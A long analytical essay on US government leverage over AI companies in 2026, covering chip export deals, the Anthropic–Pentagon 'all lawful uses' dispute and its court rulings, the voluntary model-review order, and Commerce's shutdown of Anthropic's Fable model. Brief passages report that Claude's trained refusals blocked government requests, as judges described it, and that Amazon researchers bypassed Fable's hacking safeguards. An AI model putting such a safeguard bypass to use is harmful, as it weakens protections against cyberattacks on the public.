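In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who is unconnected to the senator's proposal, say the government should take over the leading labs if investors give up on them. They argue that the labs may never make a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train and lose most of their value within months, and free competitors are close behind. Under their plan, researchers would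 work in something like the national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the data centers.

They argue that public ownership would let society limit training runs according to their costs and benefits to the public, instead of repeating them at ever larger scale to impress investors. That would give the government a real way to restrain development, but its use would depend on who runs the agency. Congress could impose caution if it wanted to, but a president who wanted the best military AI as soon as possible would have fewer people able to obstruct him than he has now. Their plan also applies only if the companies collapse, whereas a government is most likely to want shares when their price is rising.

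### Which reading the deals support

The H20 and H200 decisions partly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Nvidia lobbied openly for both, policy moved in its direction, and the administration's own April 2025 limit provides a baseline that doesn't depend on critics. But there is no good way to separate Huang's influence from the trade talks with China and the belief that American chips would hold back Huawei. Trump also charged Nvidia 25% and refused to allow Blackwell sales, which would be odd if Nvidia had simply captured the policy.

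State enlistment explains these cases less well. Nvidia was eager to sell to China, and the government required it only to pay. The Intel stake is a somewhat better example of enlistment, since officials wanted an American firm to keep making advanced chips, but Intel intended to do that anyway and had already been promised grants for it.

A simpler description is that the government found it could charge companies for decisions they badly need. It can do this even if officials don't believe the companies' arguments and the companies don't serve the state's plans. Charging also gives the government its own reason not to restrain whatever it earns money from.

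That reason would be much stronger with a stake in an AI lab than it is with chips. Suppose the government owned 5% of a lab worth $1 trillion, a figure investors were discussing for OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Its shares would be worth $50 billion. If regulators held back an unsafe model for six months and the lab's value fell by 10%, the government would lose $5 billion on paper, and the loss would be in the news the same day. The shares would therefore mainly give the government a reason to hurry. They would also lose value if the model caused a disaster, but the government would have to deal with a disaster whether or not it owned shares, so owning them adds little reason for caution.

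The government's revenue from chip sales may not decide whether it allows them. Governments earn a lot from tobacco and still restrict it. They also collect income tax from every profitable company, so they always have some interest in letting sales go ahead. The November 2026 rules are weak evidence that this government will tighten controls despite its cut, because smuggled and rented chips bring in no tariff revenue, and an administration that cared only about revenue would have wanted to stop them too. Blackwell is a better test because those chips cost far more than the H200 and a 25% tariff on them would bring in far more, yet as of early December 2026 Trump has not let Nvidia sell them to China.

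## Military contracts and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Nvidia needs a license to sell its best chips to China, which gives the government leverage. In 2024, AI developers needed no license to sell software in the United States, and several had rules against military work, so the Pentagon had to attract them as suppliers. It did so for about two years without a public dispute. In February 2026, Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, and the government tried to cut the company off from every federal agency and military contractor. Records from the two lawsuits that followed show in unusual detail what each side wanted.

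### How the companies became military suppliers

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company removed those words. It kept a ban on developing weapons or harming people, and said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency.

Anthropic loosened its rules more gradually. In June 2024 it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use its Claude models to analyze foreign intelligence, but it still banned weapons design and malicious cyber operations. By January 2026, the terms covering Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

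Meta had forbidden military use of its Llama models, which anyone can download. In November 2024 it made an exception for American defense agencies and their contractors, days after news that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on Llama despite the ban. Anthropic's agreement with Palantir came the same week, and OpenAI's partnership with Anduril a month later. In February 2025 Google withdrew its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

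Both sides wanted the deals. No official is known to have threatened any of these companies, and there is no reason to think that they would otherwise have kept their rules, so this isn't enlistment. It isn't capture either, because the companies changed their own rules and not the government's.

### What the contracts were worth

The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with the four main developers each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon could spend much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $25 million a quarter on average. The revenue figures below come from Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026.

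| | July to September 2025 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.4 billion | $17 billion |
| Whole $200 million ceiling, as a share of that revenue | 14% | 1.2% |
| One quarter's portion ($25 million), as a share of that revenue | 1.8% | 0.15% |

Anthropic could therefore lose the contract without much financial harm, unlike Lockheed Martin, which depends on government orders. The sum was also trivial for the Pentagon, whose budget is around $1 trillion a year.

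Anthropic alleged much larger losses in court. It estimated that the full set of government measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, it is at least ten times the contract's ceiling. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for work at the Food and Drug Administration. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company says the designation has already cost it billions.

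These estimates come from a litigant, and Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year when it was supposedly in danger. Government lawyers made a similar point about its growth in the spring, but Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, gave it little weight because she had already blocked the measures by then. It is hard to know what would have happened without her order, but the government's power clearly came mostly from Anthropic's other customers, who had their own military contracts to protect.

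The Pentagon needed the technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but added that he had many other vendors to choose from.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon used a special version of Claude with looser terms than commercial customers get. Those terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and no direct view of how the Pentagon used the model. Both limits were already in place when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed the 2025 contract.

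The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two exclusions. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

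A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in either of the uses Anthropic had excluded. The underlying dispute was over who decides in doubtful cases, and a standard of "lawful" use gives the government wide discretion. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgment but doesn't ban such weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. Agencies can also buy Americans' personal data from commercial brokers, and a capable model could assemble it into profiles of millions of people.

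In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Amodei argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible and that existing law did not address them. He objected to autonomous weapons because Anthropic, which had trained and tested Claude, didn't believe it was reliable enough to be used in them safely. This objection concerned Claude's current abilities, so it didn't rule out using a later model.

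Michael's best argument was practical. By his account, Anthropic proposed in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the exclusions, but no commander would want to call a software company during an attack. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more broadly that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to conduct a war, and that a vendor that can withhold or set conditions on vital technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court.

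The Pentagon also cited a conversation about the January 3 operation in which American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned the use of Claude in the operation when speaking to a contractor. Michael took this as a sign that the company might interfere with a future operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and there is no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

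### The Defense Production Act threat and the break

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop anyone affiliated with the Pentagon from working with it. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

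Using the act would have been the clearest example of enlistment in this dispute, but it might not have worked. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but its regulations allow a supplier to reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and the Pentagon never tested this in court.

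Lin treated the threat as evidence that the Pentagon didn't think Anthropic was dangerous, since a company can't be both essential to national security and a menace to it. That goes a little far, because a military that depends heavily on a supplier has more reason to worry about whether it can trust that supplier. But compelling a company to provide software for war would make little sense if the Pentagon suspected it of sabotage.

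On February 26 Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor, supplier or partner could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, his statement would have barred an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer customer emails.

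The negotiations continued anyway. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received official notice of the designation the same day.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic had to file two suits on March 9. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) explains that challenges to designations under one of the laws go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and that this court generally can't be the first to hear the company's other claims. Anthropic therefore filed those in the district court in California.

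| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense bill for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that an agency buys |
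| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld, September 25, 2026 |

Both laws require the official to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The differences in the second and third rows were enough for two judges to reach opposite results on the same facts. It is difficult to call a San Francisco company an adversary for arguing openly about a contract, but easier to say that "any person" might "manipulate" a product.

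Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She read section 3252 as a law against covert acts and hacking. The Pentagon's entire case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which no one contradicted, that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model doesn't change, and a new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one.

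Government lawyers then fell back on the argument that AI models are opaque, so a future version might contain something nobody had detected. Lin replied that this is true of every company's models. Anthropic differed only in that officials no longer trusted it, and their stated reasons included its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She concluded that they had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that they had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand. The ruling struck down the designation, Trump's order to the agencies, and Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic.

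### The appeals court's reasons

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic from the start, refusing on April 8 to suspend the section 4713 designation. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

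Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao sounded doubtful about Anthropic's case at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology "a fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen Henderson, told the lawyers, "For the life of me, I do not see any evidence of maliciousness" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

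The court divided the same way on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They relied on how Anthropic trains Claude. The company builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The argument over the military operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. In the majority's view, training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", Katsas wrote, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

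This reading also let the majority set aside the evidence that Anthropic has no remote switch, since the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes each of them. The majority accepted that Hegseth could reject less intrusive measures because he preferred a clean break to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. Hegseth had also claimed urgency to skip the advance notice that the law requires. The majority thought that any error was harmless, because Anthropic responded later and Hegseth still refused to change his mind.

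Henderson thought the law didn't cover Anthropic. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deceit, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (In the Clearinghouse's summary, she argues the reverse, but Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both confirm that she found the action unauthorized.)

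The wording gives both sides some support. Congress had the 2011 law as a model when it wrote the 2018 one, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person", which suggests it wanted a broader rule. It also attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, which would be pointless if every item required malice. Henderson's reading is stronger on consequences. Every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition a defense secretary could designate any of them. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own statements suggest it had different threats in mind (Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*).

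There is also a gap between the risk that the majority described and the demand that started the dispute. The majority worried about restrictions inside the model, but Hegseth had demanded the removal of two clauses from a contract. Anthropic could have signed on February 27 and still trained the next Claude to refuse whatever it liked. Government lawyers in California said as much when they argued that the danger existed "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". ("DoW" is the Department of War, the Pentagon's current name for itself.)

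### Speech or contract

The courts also disagreed about free speech, which the difference between the two laws doesn't explain. Judges Lin and Katsas considered the same events, but Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a major reason for the penalties, while Katsas found no causal connection between the two.

Katsas relied on the timing of the designation. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still gave it a contract. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January 2026 that called for limits on AI weapons. It acted only when he refused the clause. This is good evidence that general advocacy didn't provoke the designation. It is weaker evidence that the refusal did, because Amodei refused in a public statement, and the timing can't separate the effect of the refusal from the effect of the publicity.

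The order of events supports Katsas on one point. On February 24, two days before that statement, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic did not sign. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the talks for publicity, which would be irrelevant if only the clause mattered. Both the clause and the publicity probably mattered.

The dispute fits the enlistment reading only if the government penalized Anthropic for the strategic aim of getting unrestricted use of a military technology, rather than to punish a critic out of pride or political interest. Amodei told employees in an internal memo that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it supported AI regulation, kept its exclusions and did not support Trump. Of these reasons, only the exclusions would make this a case of enlistment.

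### Where the lawsuits stand

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse found three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

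The section 4713 designation stands for now, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what its contractors build for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its ordinary commercial dealings with defense companies. The export controls that the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's models in June are a separate matter.

### Whether the Pentagon was only an unhappy customer

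The main alternative to the enlistment reading is that the dispute was ordinary bargaining, in which a buyer who dislikes a supplier's terms goes elsewhere. Katsas described the dispute roughly this way, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked. If bargaining fully explains the dispute, it is not evidence that the government has special power over AI companies.

One way to test it is to ask which of the government's actions an ordinary customer could have taken.

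| What the government did or threatened | Could an ordinary buyer do it? |
|---|---|
| End the Pentagon's own use of Claude | Yes |
| Keep Claude out of products that contractors make for the Pentagon | Yes, through its contracts |
| Stop civilian agencies from using Claude | Only if it did the buying for all of them |
| Forbid contractors to have any business with Anthropic | No |
| Compel supply under the Defense Production Act | No |
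| Threaten criminal consequences if Anthropic didn't help with the phase-out | No |

The measures in the first two rows would have been enough for the Pentagon to stop using Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor", according to an analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law.

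The government answered that ordinary purchasing powers wouldn't cover the use of Claude in subcontractors' work. This concern is reasonable, since software can be used several layers down in a weapons program. But Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that existing rules stop contractors from giving most larger subcontracts to an excluded company.

In court, the government narrowed its position to one that looks much more like a customer's choice than what Hegseth announced. Its lawyers conceded that no law supported his ban on all commercial activity. They said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and that the section 3252 designation didn't stop a contractor from writing military software with Claude under a general license, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

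In the first weeks after the announcement, contractors had already begun to review their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. Hegseth never withdrew his post. The buyer explanation therefore accounts for the end of the contract but not for the attempt to take away Anthropic's other customers. Lin thought the attempt was meant as a public example, probably for other AI companies and defense contractors.

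That partly supports the enlistment reading, but enlistment also requires the company to change what it does, and Anthropic kept its two exclusions. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the government used force, like the sentry who has to shoot, and did not get the unrestricted model it wanted. Anthropic had changed its terms earlier, under pressure in the ordinary negotiations, when it gave up most of its other restrictions to keep the work.

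### Six more months of Claude

Hegseth barred contractors from doing any business with Anthropic "effective immediately", and in the same post required the company to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that this was a contradiction, because if Claude was too dangerous for contractors to use, the military shouldn't have been using it during active operations.

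Phasing out Anthropic's software makes some sense, because nobody can remove software from classified systems overnight and an abrupt halt could endanger the people who rely on it. A phase-out also fits the majority's theory of the risk fairly well. If the danger lies in how Anthropic trains future versions, the version already installed is tolerable for a few months.

Using Claude for another six months doesn't fit Michael's warning that Anthropic might disable it in the middle of a battle, since that could have happened on any day of that period. It also undermines the claim of urgency. If the department could keep using Claude until late summer, it could have given Anthropic a few weeks to answer the accusation before acting.

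The transition looks like enlistment in one respect, because Trump openly threatened to compel work for the military. He warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make Anthropic comply during the phase-out, and mentioned criminal consequences. But Anthropic had already offered to help, so the threat doesn't show whether the government could have made it stay if it had wanted to leave at once.

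Later events make it even harder to believe that officials saw the company as a saboteur. In April Anthropic briefed several agencies on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy Mythos. The section 4713 designation was in force at the time.

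### What rivals' acceptance shows

OpenAI announced its agreement for work on classified networks within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for such work earlier that week. On the enlistment reading, the other companies complied after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

The dates don't support very well the idea that other companies signed because they felt threatened. xAI agreed before the government had penalized anyone. OpenAI must also have been negotiating before the designation, since an agreement for classified systems takes more than an evening to draft. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that other vendors had "never raised" its concerns. If he was right, those vendors didn't need a threat to accept the terms. A company that sees a chance to replace a competitor will also sign without one.

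OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon allowed all lawful uses, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Within days, after public criticism, the two sides added explicit language on surveillance of Americans. In a memo, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral critic, since Anthropic had just lost the Pentagon as a customer to OpenAI. Still, if OpenAI's description is fair, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those for which it had just blacklisted Anthropic.

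The Pentagon most likely accepted OpenAI's limits because OpenAI tied them to existing law, which leaves the government to interpret them. Anthropic's exclusions would have applied even to lawful uses. Hegseth's complaint that Anthropic wanted "veto power" over military decisions is consistent with this explanation.

The rivals' agreements show that the Pentagon had alternatives. These alternatives made Anthropic's refusal less of a problem for the military, and so less effective as a restraint. A developer that keeps its own model out of autonomous weapons can't keep AI out of them if two competitors will supply theirs. Having them also weakens the government's case for extreme measures, because a buyer with several willing suppliers has little reason to ruin one that declines.

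OpenAI said that the government should not have designated Anthropic, even though OpenAI stood to gain from the designation. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did four technology trade associations. Groups representing government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Henderson expected the next supplier to face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The briefs show that contractors were afraid, but not that their fear changed any company's contract.

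## Government power over the release of new models

The Pentagon never got the unrestricted version of Claude that it demanded in February 2026. In June, however, Anthropic took its two newest models offline within five hours of receiving a demand letter from the Commerce Department. Twenty-two days earlier, President Trump had called off a much milder measure, a voluntary review of new models, after people from the technology industry phoned him. The cancellation looks like industry capture, while the shutdown makes the government look able to command a company. Many of the same officials took part in both events.

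### Mythos and the testing agreements

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. It first gave the model to twelve American technology and financial firms so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. It then gave access to about 40 more software companies. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, held an urgent meeting with financial executives about the model.

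The administration had spent its first year removing rules on AI. On May 5 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), the center can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need these versions to see what a user would gain by getting around the safeguards. The center can't block the release of a model that does badly.

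Both sides wanted these agreements, so the agreements don't show which side had more power. But Axios's *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that people at the labs said they were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps". If so, the prospect of harsher rules had some influence on the labs before anyone had written them, which is slight evidence of enlistment.

The government was already controlling access to Mythos informally. The White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving the model to more companies (Kahn, 2026, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*). The White House didn't scrutinize OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, although OpenAI and the British government found in tests that it was almost as capable.

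### The signing that Trump called off

Officials spent weeks writing an executive order to make this a regular procedure, and they disagreed about who should run it. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing, the intelligence agencies also wanted the job, and Bessent was handling most of the response to Mythos. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models roughly as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

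The draft executive order was voluntary. The day before the planned signing, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* that the order would postpone deciding what to do if the government found a model dangerous.

The White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on May 21. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on planes, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had phoned the president that morning, and an official said the call "derailed it". Sacks had attended briefings on the order that week and had reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. Kahn cites reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models,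 made similar calls.

Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and help China catch up. Trump gave reporters much the same reason, saying "we're leading China, we're leading everybody". Both were making the China race argument, which succeeded against a non-binding measure.

The calls are better evidence of influence than most lobbying, because Trump had already sent the invitations and the other explanations are weaker. Politico reported that some chief executives couldn't attend and planned to send deputies, which would explain a new date but not a change in the text. Another source said that Trump "just hates regulation", but he presumably held that view the day before, so it wouldn't explain the timing.

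The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favored the review, so the callers defeated two of the leading labs as well as Bessent and his allies in the government. That same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had urged him to go further and make testing compulsory.

### The two texts

Trump signed a revised order privately on June 2. The table compares the May draft, reproduced in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, with the signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

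| Clause | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (section 1) | Credits American leadership partly to light regulation | Same |
| Cyber defense (section 2) | Agencies harden their own systems; the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws | Same |
| Who designs the review (section 3) | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, consulting the head of the standards institute NIST, among others | Same, except that they consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NIST |
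| Which models it covers (3a) | The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of hacking ability | Same |
| Early access for the government (3b) | Up to 90 days before other "trusted partners" get the model | Up to 30 days before |
| Choice of trusted partners (3b) | Developer and government together | Same |
| Licensing (3c) | Section 3 authorizes no mandatory license or approval | Same |
| Crime (section 4) | Prosecutors give priority to hacking with AI | Same |

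Apart from minor wording changes, the only differences are the shorter window and the higher-ranking Commerce official. The official's rank may matter more than it seems to, since Commerce was the department that acted ten days later, though under a different law.

Both texts count the 90 or 30 days back from the day when trusted partners get the model, although news reports often described the window as running up to public release. Neither text limits how long partners may have the model before the public does, so a developer that gives the government 30 days and its partners another 60 waits 90 days in total. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could have offered a week under either text. The number mostly sets an expectation. A company that offers 20 days seems more cooperative when the maximum is 30 than when it is 90.

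Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day review, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The cut from 90 days to 30 gave them 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition after the cut, although a 30-day review can turn into a licensing system as easily as a 90-day one. Either delay was his real concern or he accepted the best terms he could get.

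Sean Cooksey of BGR, a lobbying firm, thought Sacks had won a battle and "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document anyway. CSIS concluded nearly the opposite, that accelerationists (people who want AI to advance as fast as possible) still dominate the administration. It noted that the big developers already let the government test their models, so the order mainly extends that practice to more agencies. It also thought the delay confirmed that leading executives can delay White House policy or let it proceed.

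The disagreement is largely about which earlier proposal to compare the order with. Industry opponents of review gained little relative to the May draft but a lot relative to the licensing that Hassett proposed. However, Wiles had also resisted Hassett's proposal, and there is no sign that her view came from a company. CSIS also understates how much the order changes by bringing in agencies with classified knowledge of foreign hackers and giving the government a say in who gets a powerful model first.

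By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the May episode is a fairly good case of small-scale capture. The callers intended to weaken a security measure and very probably did. The proven effects were a twelve-day delay and a lower ceiling on a voluntary review. Also, no statute provides a baseline for the public interest, and people who favor some review can reasonably disagree about whether 30 days is enough.

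### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with added safeguards meant to block help with hacking. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to selected users.

By then security officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic. They had approved 111 organizations, many of them overseas, to get Mythos. Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to the company says Anthropic quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out. But *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios,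 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who says the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. The rest happened in about a day and a half (times are Eastern):

- **Thursday, June 11:** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentions the finding on a scheduled call with White House officials about something else. They send him to Bessent, and the two men speak the same day.
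- **Thursday evening and Friday morning:** At least five other companies also call senior officials.
- **Early Friday:** Officials try for hours to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by one official's account.
- **Friday, 1 p.m.:** The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models.
- **5:21 p.m.:** A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrives.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lose access.

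The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no earlier sign that officials saw the export of Fable as a security threat.

Anthropic and the government also disagree about the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert who saw Amazon's report through Anthropic, agreed that the response seemed disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access. The government published no technical findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the 18 days of restrictions made anyone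 safer.

Amazon's part in this is hard to interpret. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which had just filed for a stock market listing, so Amazon had a lot to lose from a shutdown. It also sells its own AI models and rents computing power to many developers and agencies. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models worried him, and nobody has shown that he asked for a ban. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security. The five other companies, which Axios does not name, may matter more. If they were Anthropic's competitors, this could be an example of firms using the state against a rival, as Stigler described, though an unusual one because they demanded more restraint.

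### The "is informed" letter

Export rules normally work through a public list of goods that need a license. But the Commerce Department can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs one, if officials see a risk that the product will reach, for example, a foreign military. This "is informed" letter binds the company immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish it or invite comments first. Nvidia learned of the license requirement for its H20 chip in much the same way.

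*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, describes a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving either of two AI models to any "foreign person" anywhere, "until further notice", or face criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The restriction also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, because showing them controlled technology counts as a "deemed export". Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were American, so it shut out everyone.

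A law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a rule against sales that might help foreign military intelligence. The firm considers the letter novel in three ways:

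- The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A Biden-era rule covered only model weights.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. Three of its own published opinions, from 2009 to 2014, say that remote use of software isn't one, and Congress is considering a bill to give it this power.
- The military intelligence rule concerns specific countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered the whole world.

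Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A software company with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. Anthropic complied and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply chain risk.

The Pentagon's punishment had not made Anthropic drop its exclusions, but in June the threat of penalties was enough to make it comply, which is power in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. The stakes also differed, since the February demand would have changed what Claude could be used for, perhaps permanently, while the June order interrupted sales of two models. In June, a quick settlement was probably worth more to Anthropic than a slow victory in court.

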